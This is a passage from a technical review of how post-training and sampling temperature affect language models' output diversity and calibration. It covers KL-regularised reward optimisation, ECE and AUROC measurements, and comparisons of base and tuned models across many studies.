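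Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach p, can add another difference between the models even when p is the same for both. With p = 0.9, the base model in the example keeps all three options, since A and B reach only 0.8. The sharpened model's A and B reach 0.93, so it never outputs C.

Ansari measured the effect of top-p sampling by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 typically moved only 0.035 of the probability, while tuning increased the distance from an even spread by between 0.115 and 0.831. The tuned models' narrow choice of numbers therefore came from the models, not from top-p. But top-p can have a much larger effect in individual cases. For Qwen3-0.6B at temperature 0.7, adding top-p cut the possible answers from 30 to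 5 on one computer and to 11 on another that stored numbers in a different format.

### When post-training amounts to sharpening

Whether changing the sampling temperature can undo reinforcement learning depends on what the training rewarded. Developers often train a model π to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers y that π gives to a prompt x. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

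*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. It differentiates the objective with respect to the probability of one answer, adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and sets the result to zero:

r(x,y) − β(log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y|x) gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

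Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Sharpening by a factor α would instead make π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x)^α. The two agree only if

r(x,y) = β(α − 1) log π₀(y|x) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The reward must therefore rise in a straight line with the log-probability that the starting model already gave the answer. For one temperature to undo the training on every prompt, α must also be the same for all of them.

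A developer can deliberately reward a model for answers to which it already assigns high probability. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. The optimum is then a sharpened version of the starting model, with its probabilities raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β and renormalised, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Training on human preferences may partly do the same. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which is often text to which the starting model assigns high probability. If the reward combines this preference with a judgement of quality, training sharpens the model and can also change how its answers rank by probability.

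A reward for correct answers generally does not meet the condition. Suppose only B is correct among the same three options, β = 0.5, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then multiplies B's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the probabilities become 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. B is now more likely than A, which reverses their original order, so no temperature can restore the starting model.

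Even rewarding the model's most likely answer differs from sharpening. If only A is correct, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The ratio of A to B rises from 5:3 to about 12:1, while the ratio of B to C stays at 3:2. A temperature of about 4.9 would restore the first ratio, but the second keeps its original value only at a temperature of 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, however small β is.

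These results describe an ideal optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) that several recent recipes drop the KL penalty, and the formula does not apply to them. The starting model π₀ is also often an SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so reinforcement learning could sharpen it perfectly and still produce a model that would not match the base at any temperature.

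Temperature acts on one token at a time, while the reward usually applies to a whole answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two kinds of sharpening differ. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are the same answer beginning with "yes", while 60% begin with "no" and divide equally among three continuations. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them raises the share of "yes" to 57%, because the single "yes" answer is more probable than any one "no" answer. Sampling each token at T = 0.5 lowers it to 31%, because "no" is the more probable first word.

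The reverse correction fails for the same reason. If training sharpened the probabilities of whole answers, sampling the trained model at T = 2 would give "yes" 54% of the time, not the original 40%. The table's exact restoration works when a single token decides the answer, as with a multiple-choice letter, but not for essays or long solutions.

Researchers disagree about how much of RLVR's effect is sharpening in practice. Karan and Du developed a way to sample whole answers from an approximately sharpened base model, and its results nearly matched reinforcement learning's. Mittal and colleagues compared the two directly and found sharpening less reliable, especially on hard problems. But their three starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison covers a later stage of post-training, not the whole step from a base model.

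In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that power samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that generating several answers and selecting among them largely reproduces the samplers' gains. Matching an RL-trained model's score with such a sampler is therefore weak evidence that the RL-trained model is a sharpened version of its base model.

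### Choosing temperatures for a fair test

Testing both models at **equal temperature** shows how they differ under one sampling setting. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used 0.6 for both because the base model's performance dropped above 1.0, while the RL-trained model's stayed fairly stable. Models at the same temperature can still differ in randomness, which is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally probable. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model's entropy at 0.6 was 0.47 and the RL-trained model's was 0.22.

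Sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p has the advantage of leaving each model's probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding removes the randomness but compares only the most probable tokens, and when two tokens are nearly tied, small numerical differences can still change the result. Ansari ran the same models on two computers with different number formats, and the top choices on the two computers agreed in only 117 of 125 greedy comparisons.

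Testing each model at its **recommended temperature** shows what people get if they follow the developer's advice, which for the Olmo 3 base is to sample at 1.0. If the advice differs between models, this comparison cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the settings.

**Matched entropy** tests whether a difference remains once both models are equally random. The study of RLVR raised the RL-trained model's temperature to 0.9 on AMC23, which brought its entropy to the base model's 0.47. Matching entropy is useful for testing a claim about reasoning, where lower randomness might explain the result. It is wrong for testing whether post-training reduced randomness, because it removes the effect under study. Models with the same entropy can still have different preferences, as the swapped model in the table shows.

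Raising the temperature far enough to match another model can also ruin the text. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models at temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most, the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 and collapsed at higher temperatures. A researcher can easily recalculate the probabilities of three answer letters at T = 2.5, but a model writing a long answer at that temperature would probably produce nonsense. The researcher could instead lower the base model's temperature, which keeps the text readable but tests a less varied version of that model.

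## Calibration of answer-letter probabilities

Most evidence that post-training makes models overconfident comes from multiple-choice tests. On these tests, researchers can measure confidence without sampling, by taking the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as its confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

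The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and |B_m| is the number of answers in that set. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into three bins.

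| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11. This model is overconfident in every bin, but an underconfident model could have the same ECE, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

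ECE also does not measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers measure that with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.74. Changing its three confidence levels to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.88 would reduce its ECE to 0 and leave its AUROC at 0.74. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and got 70% right would also have an ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

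Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and contrast ECE with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones.

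### The temperature repair

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, made an early version of the claim about post-training. It tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The large models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options, and examples in the prompt improved their calibration further. Calibration worsened when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", and the largest model chose that option too rarely even after seeing five examples.

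Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on a model tuned with RLHF. The model appeared very badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

In 2023, OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after RLHF. Later papers often cite them as evidence that RLHF harms calibration, although the plots cover only one model. Developers have not kept publishing such plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3.

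Dividing the RLHF model's logits by 2.5 repaired its calibration without changing which letters it chose, so its answers were not the problem. On two-option questions, changing the temperature also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

The tuned model's better calibration at a higher temperature is consistent with post-training having only sharpened the letter probabilities, but doesn't prove it. ECE averages over many questions, so a higher temperature can lower it even if the tuned model ranks different letters highest than the base model does. Testing for sharpening requires comparing the two models' probabilities on each question.

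*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) came closer to such a test. For each of seven tasks, He, Cui and colleagues found the temperature that brought the letter probabilities of Llama-2-Chat 70B, a tuned model from Meta, closest to those of its base. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the best temperature was 2.27, close to the 2.5 of Kadavath and colleagues. But it was 1.25 on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, and 3.62 on a test of recognising toxic comments.

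He and colleagues also tried a fixed temperature of 2.5 on every MMLU subject. It lowered ECE in 42 subjects and raised it in 15. ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.15 in econometrics but rose from 0.07 to 0.24 in jurisprudence. This was probably because the model had been only slightly overconfident in jurisprudence, and the higher temperature made it underconfident. A single temperature is therefore a good rough correction, but it does not recover the base model.

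The best temperature also varies in tests on newer models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) used 40,000 two-option questions about latitude and found that a temperature of 3.3 gave Google's Gemma 3 12B its lowest ECE. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), fitted temperatures improved Gemma 4 12B by 10.0 points and Gemma 4 31B by 6.7, on the paper's own Capability score rather than on ECE. Many of the fitted temperatures for Qwen models that the researchers had trained themselves were below 1, which means that these models had been underconfident and that training does not always make models overconfident.

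### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A base model can be unsure which option is right, or unsure whether to reply with a letter at all. He and colleagues separate the two by writing the probability of a letter as a product:

p(letter | question) = p(letter | question, letter format) × p(letter format | question)

Suppose a base model puts 20% of its probability on the four answer letters, including 14% on B, and the rest on other ways of starting a reply, such as "Let's think step by step". Its measured confidence in B is 14%, but when it answers with a letter, it chooses B 70% of the time. If such answers are right 70% of the time, its measured confidence is 56 percentage points too low, even though its uncertainty about the answer is perfectly calibrated.

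He et al. found this pattern in Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples, the models assigned little probability to the answer letters and were underconfident. Adding five solved examples, which showed the answer format, sharply reduced their expected calibration error (ECE). Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, so that only a letter was missing, also removed much of the miscalibration. The tuned models were overconfident with or without examples.

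In some tests without examples, the tuned model had the lower ECE. A researcher who ran only those tests would have concluded that post-training improved calibration. The tuned models' calibration also depended on the answer format. When He and colleagues put the questions into a conversation, these models were underconfident if answers were to be written as "A" and overconfident if they were to be written as "(A)".

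### Tuned weights and the chat template

Most earlier comparisons tested tuned models only in a chat format, which mixed the effect of the weights with that of the template. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects for six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned model again in its chat template. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in each case.

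| Pair | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points (hundredths on this scale), and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The Brier score worsened by 6.5 points with tuning and by another 1.5 with the template.

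Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause and that the template makes it worse. That is true on average, mostly because of the Qwen and Gemma models. For Llama 3.1 8B the two effects were almost equal, and for the 70B model the template added 2.9 points and tuning added 2.2.

The template's effect is also less certain than the effect of tuning. It raised ECE in all six pairs, but by only 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had 285 questions. With so few questions, chance could easily produce a difference of two or three points in any one pair.

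These ECE values are hard to compare with those in other papers. Sanz-Guerrero et al. say they scored the probabilities of all four options, while He et al. and Kadavath et al. scored only the top answer. But the numbers Sanz-Guerrero et al. published look like top-answer scores. A model that put all its probability on one letter and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42 if only the top answer were scored, and 0.21 if all four options were. Gemma 3 4B, with 58% accuracy in its template, has an ECE of 0.42. The comparisons within the table hold under either scoring method.

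### Asking the model how confident it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models about their confidence in three ways. The first was P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues that presents a proposed answer, asks the model whether it is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as its confidence. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage and, separately, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Each model had to judge all four answer options separately.

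When the tuned models used their chat template, the proposed answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. The table shows each method's ECE, averaged over the six pairs.

| Method | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
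| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

With the plain prompt, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base on all three methods. The template's effect was less consistent. With the answer in the assistant's turn, the template lowered the P(True) error in three of the six tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B and both sizes of Qwen3.

Moving the answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised average confidence by 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They note that sycophancy would instead have made the models more confident in the user's answers. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

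The bias also appeared outside multiple choice. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by up to 19.5 points on GSM8K's mathematics problems, 10.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 19.6 on MMLU questions without options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same bias on MMLU, with increases of 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

The weights stayed the same in this comparison, so the prompt caused the difference. But the wording changed along with the turn, from "your answer" in one prompt to "the answer" in the other, and this may account for part of the effect. The experiment also did not compare the two placements in base models, so it can't show that post-training created the bias. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that base models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. Either way, a user who wants a more realistic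 estimate can paste the model's answer into a new question and ask how likely it is to be right.

### Why harder tests give larger errors

The calibration gap between base and tuned models looks much larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven pairs of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on it, with five examples in each prompt. ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for the tuned ones. The tuned model was more accurate in three pairs and less accurate in four. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with tuning.

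These errors depend a lot on how hard the questions are. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. The tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to this on both tests, with an ECE of 0.25 on MMLU, where it got 74% right, and 0.48 on MMLU-Pro, where it got 48% right. The error nearly doubled, mostly because the model got more questions wrong while remaining almost certain. A statement such as "tuning raises ECE by 40 points" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

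Hu and colleagues also blended the weights of base and tuned models. An even blend of the two Gemma 3 12B models got 44.1% of MMLU-Pro right, more than the base model (42.4%) or the tuned model (39.8%). Its ECE was 0.27, half the tuned model's. Accuracy on this test therefore did not require poor calibration. Changing the temperature could also have reduced the ECE, but it could not have raised the accuracy.

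### Which training raises confidence

He et al. tracked calibration on MMLU through the training stages of two model lineages. In the Mistral 7B lineage, SFT left confidence unchanged and DPO raised it sharply. The SFT checkpoint was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same pattern in a Mistral lineage, measuring confidence in the meanings of open-ended answers instead of in answer letters.

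This suggests that preference tuning is responsible, but SFT also had an effect in other lineages. In He and colleagues' second lineage, which starts from Llama 1 7B, confidence rose during SFT and again during RLHF. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that SFT alone raised the number of confident errors in Tülu 3, by the paper's own criterion, from 63 to 258 (0.28% to 1.16%).

He et al. therefore ran a small training experiment to find out what raises confidence. They trained Llama 1 7B on an artificial task in which the correct option was a word named in the question. Some versions taught only the answer format, for example by preferring "(A)" to "It's (A)". Others taught the model which letter to choose.

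Training on the format alone left calibration on MMLU close to that of the base model with examples. Training on the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, although the artificial training task was unrelated to the exam subjects. DPO caused the most overconfidence when applied to the choice of letter but almost none when applied to the format, so the harm came from what the model learned from the preference pairs, not from DPO itself. These results are better causal evidence than any comparison of finished checkpoints, but they cover only one small model and one very simple task.

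The training objective also matters. Suppose that, among questions a model cannot tell apart, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. The model gives A a probability of q. SFT on the correct answers minimises the average loss

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximises

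0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. A KL penalty can keep q below 1, but nothing in it makes q stop at 0.6.

Two experiments fit this argument. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on the same data with different methods. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared SFT with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while SFT produced much better calibration, even on tasks unlike the training data.

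In both experiments, SFT trained the model on correct answers to questions like those in the test. Developers' SFT data consists largely of conversations, and the argument does not guarantee that imitating those will keep a model calibrated on exam questions. The starting model in *Know When You're Wrong* had already been post-trained, so that experiment does not measure how SFT affects a base model's calibration.

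The choice of SFT data can make a large difference to calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA-7B on equally large samples of Alpaca, written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. Alpaca harmed calibration more. With OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's after one pass through the data, then worsened with further passes. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the greater variety of the human data explains the difference, but admit this is mostly intuition.

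Calibration suffered much less when Zhu and colleagues tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. They also applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further harm. This result may not conflict with the usual view that RLHF harms calibration, because the model was already badly calibrated and the RLHF stage used LoRA, which may have limited the damage.

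Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, changed the SFT objective. Ordinary SFT gives the next token in the example a target probability of 100%. Label smoothing spreads a small share of that probability, here 10%, evenly over the whole vocabulary, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows ECE on MMLU after ordinary SFT and after SFT with label smoothing.

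| Base model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 data | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. After ordinary SFT, calibration error varied threefold across datasets for Llama 3 8B but almost not at all for Gemma 2 2B. Smoothing helped much less in the 1B and 3B Llama models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' large vocabulary and small internal vectors, which together limit how confident the models can become and so leave less overconfidence to prevent.

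### How well the premises hold

The comparisons of Llama, Qwen and Gemma use the developers' own pairs of base and tuned models, and outsiders cannot check everything the developers did to turn one into the other. Assistant-style text in the base models' training data is unlikely to explain the result, since it would probably shrink the gap between base and tuned models. We also cannot tell from these pairs whether RLHF is responsible.

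The calibration gap between base and tuned models remains when both receive the same plain prompt, which is strong evidence that the chat template does not create it. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test the base models in the chat template, so the 2.7 points could partly reflect an effect the template has on any model. Tests without examples in the prompt need particular care, because a base model that rarely answers with a letter will look badly calibrated whatever it has learned. A simple precaution is to report the total probability assigned to the answer letters.

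**Decoding.** These tests involve no sampling, but their results still depend on the temperature, and ECE is usually measured at a temperature of 1. There is good evidence that post-training worsens calibration at that setting. But choosing a different temperature afterwards can remove much of the error, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that post-training destroys the information in the letter probabilities.

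ECE measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it suits a claim about overconfidence as long as the researcher also reports the direction of the mismatch. It is a poor basis for saying that a tuned model no longer "knows what it knows". AUROC comes closer to measuring that, because it shows how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The main comparisons of base and tuned models report ECE and accuracy, so the effect of tuning on this ranking needs a separate before-and-after test.

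Between them, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Hu and colleagues tested 11 different pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU or MMLU-Pro, with two pairs appearing in both studies. The tuned model was worse calibrated in all 11, so this result is fairly dependable for the official chat versions of open text models. It is less so for other models. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning models that take both images and text improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. The size of the effect and the training stage that causes it vary too much between recipes for a single figure to represent post-training in general.

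## Calibration of stated confidence and of repeated answers

Most questions people ask a language model have no lettered options, so researchers need other ways to measure its confidence. They can sample many answers to the same question and count how often they agree, or they can ask the model to state how sure it is. The two measures can differ widely for the same model, which might answer "Canberra" in all 50 samples and still state its confidence as 70%. Post-training also affects the two measures differently.

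### Agreement among repeated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple tested repeated answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They put five worked examples in each prompt and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. A second language model reduced each sentence to a short answer and judged which ones meant the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as one answer. For most of the mathematics, software extracted the final result. The researchers took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

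The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, and asked for answers in three styles.

| Answer style | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| One word or short phrase | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Full sentence | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Step by step (mathematics only) | Underconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder problems |

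In the first two styles, base models were well calibrated in nearly all the tests, and larger models did no better on the whole than smaller ones.

The third style shows underconfidence because the measure treats the share of attempts that reach the most common answer as the model's confidence. Suppose a base model solves a problem step by step 50 times, reaching 72 in 30 attempts and various wrong results in the other 20. Its measured confidence is 60%, but on grade-school problems the most common answer is almost always right. Whether base models are calibrated therefore depends on the answer style.

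The tuned models received the examples in their chat templates and the base models did not, so the gap between them includes any effect of the template. A comparison of three Mistral 7B checkpoints is more informative because both tuned checkpoints, SFT and DPO, used a chat template. The DPO checkpoint was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT checkpoint were better calibrated. The template alone can't explain the difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. This result agrees with those for letter probabilities in Mistral models, but it covers only one lineage.

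### Why next-token training can produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results by the training objective. Pretraining minimises log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, counting every wording of it, but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each of these wordings by about 0.64 and rescaling would bring the total down to 60%. The wordings keep their relative probabilities, so the only part of the loss that changes is the part that depends on the split between the favourite answer and everything else:

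before: −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

after: −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The adjustment lowers the loss, so the miscalibrated model had not reached the lowest loss available to it. Nakkiran and colleagues proved more generally that a model's repeated answers are perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss on those questions.

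The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give its most common answer. It can probably do this when asked for the capital of Australia. For a long mathematics problem, it usually can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem, which would explain why calibration fails in the step-by-step style.

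To test this explanation, the researchers trained small LoRA additions to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. The predictions were poor for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which were also the cases with large calibration errors. This is good support for the theory, although it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

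SFT also minimises log loss, so the argument extends to it if the test questions resemble the training data. Preference tuning has no such guarantee. DPO does use a logarithmic loss, but as *Know When You're Wrong* points out, this loss measures how well the model predicts which answer people prefer, not how probable each answer should be. If r is the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability, DPO's prediction that A beats B is

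r_A^β / (r_A^β + r_B^β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives A and B 50% each, and A is the better answer in 60% of cases. The loss is lowest when (r_A/r_B)^β = 60/40. With β = 0.1, r_A must be 1.5^10, or about 58, times r_B. The trained model then gives A a probability of 98%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

Under the theory, nothing in the preference-tuning objective prevents miscalibration, though a preference-tuned model may still be calibrated. The theory also does not guarantee that base models are calibrated on unusual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, as a likely exception to base-model calibration.

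### The same question in different words

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, used AUROC to measure how well the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B rank right answers above wrong ones. They collected 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. In one condition, all 12 answers came from a single wording of the question, and in another, from six paraphrases with two answers each. The table shows the AUROC in each condition.

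| Test | Wordings | Base | Chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.083 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.045 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.778 | 0.681 | 0.097 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.048 |

Paraphrasing barely changed the base model's result but improved the chat model's, roughly halving the base model's lead. The chat model's answers depended more on the exact wording, so repeating one wording hid some of its uncertainty. Using only one wording would have led a researcher to overestimate how much information about correctness post-training had removed.

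The low sampling temperature of 0.6 may explain part of the remaining gap. If post-training sharpened the chat model's probabilities, its 12 answers would often be identical at this temperature, leaving little variation to rank by. In tests on GPT-3.5, Cox and colleagues found that raising the temperature improved the ranking but lowered accuracy, while paraphrasing improved the ranking without lowering accuracy.

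### Asking the model how sure it is

A well-known result seems to contradict the claim that post-training harms calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five models tuned with RLHF on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, and concluded that the models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their probabilities. Most of the companies did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples, grouped by meaning. The comparison is therefore between stated confidence and repeated answers. The table gives the ECE of each method, averaged over the three tests.

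| Model | Agreement among ten samples | One guess with a stated probability | Four guesses, each with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Asking for one guess helped modestly, and not at all for Claude 1, while asking for four helped much more, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. The benefit was mixed for Llama 2. On trivia and science questions, its stated confidence was worse than agreement among its sampled answers at identifying which answers to trust.

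These results compare two measures of confidence within each tuned model, whereas a claim about the effect of post-training requires comparing a base model with a tuned one on the same measure. Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.05 on repeated answers, and its tuned version has 0.25 on repeated answers and 0.15 on stated confidence. The tuned model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its repeated answers, but post-training has still made the calibration of repeated answers much worse. Tian and colleagues also found that the probabilities of Llama 2 70B were generally better calibrated before RLHF than after. They did not ask base models to state their confidence, so their results cannot show whether post-training improved the calibration of stated confidence.

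Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, made that comparison for three pairs of base and tuned models on three multiple-choice tests. Tuning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in all nine cases. It also raised stated confidence in all nine, which improved the calibration of stated confidence in six. In five of those six, the base model had been underconfident. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 82% right both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% and its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.09. On MMLU, its average stated confidence rose from 48% to 92%, but it got only 68% right after tuning, and its ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.24. Whether the increase in stated confidence helped depended mostly on how low the confidence had been and how hard the test was.

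Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found stated confidence worse calibrated in all six of their tuned models, probably because their models rated all four options, while Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. A model that always states 90% confidence is too confident by 65 points on average when it rates every option, since only a quarter of them are right. If it rates only its own answers and 80% of them are right, it is too confident by 10 points. The two studies measure different things, so neither refutes the other.

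The result of Tian and colleagues also does not hold for every tuned model. A tuned model's stated confidence was not better calibrated than its answer probabilities in any of Proskurina and colleagues' nine cases. These models were much smaller than most of those in Tian and colleagues' 2023 study, and Proskurina and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

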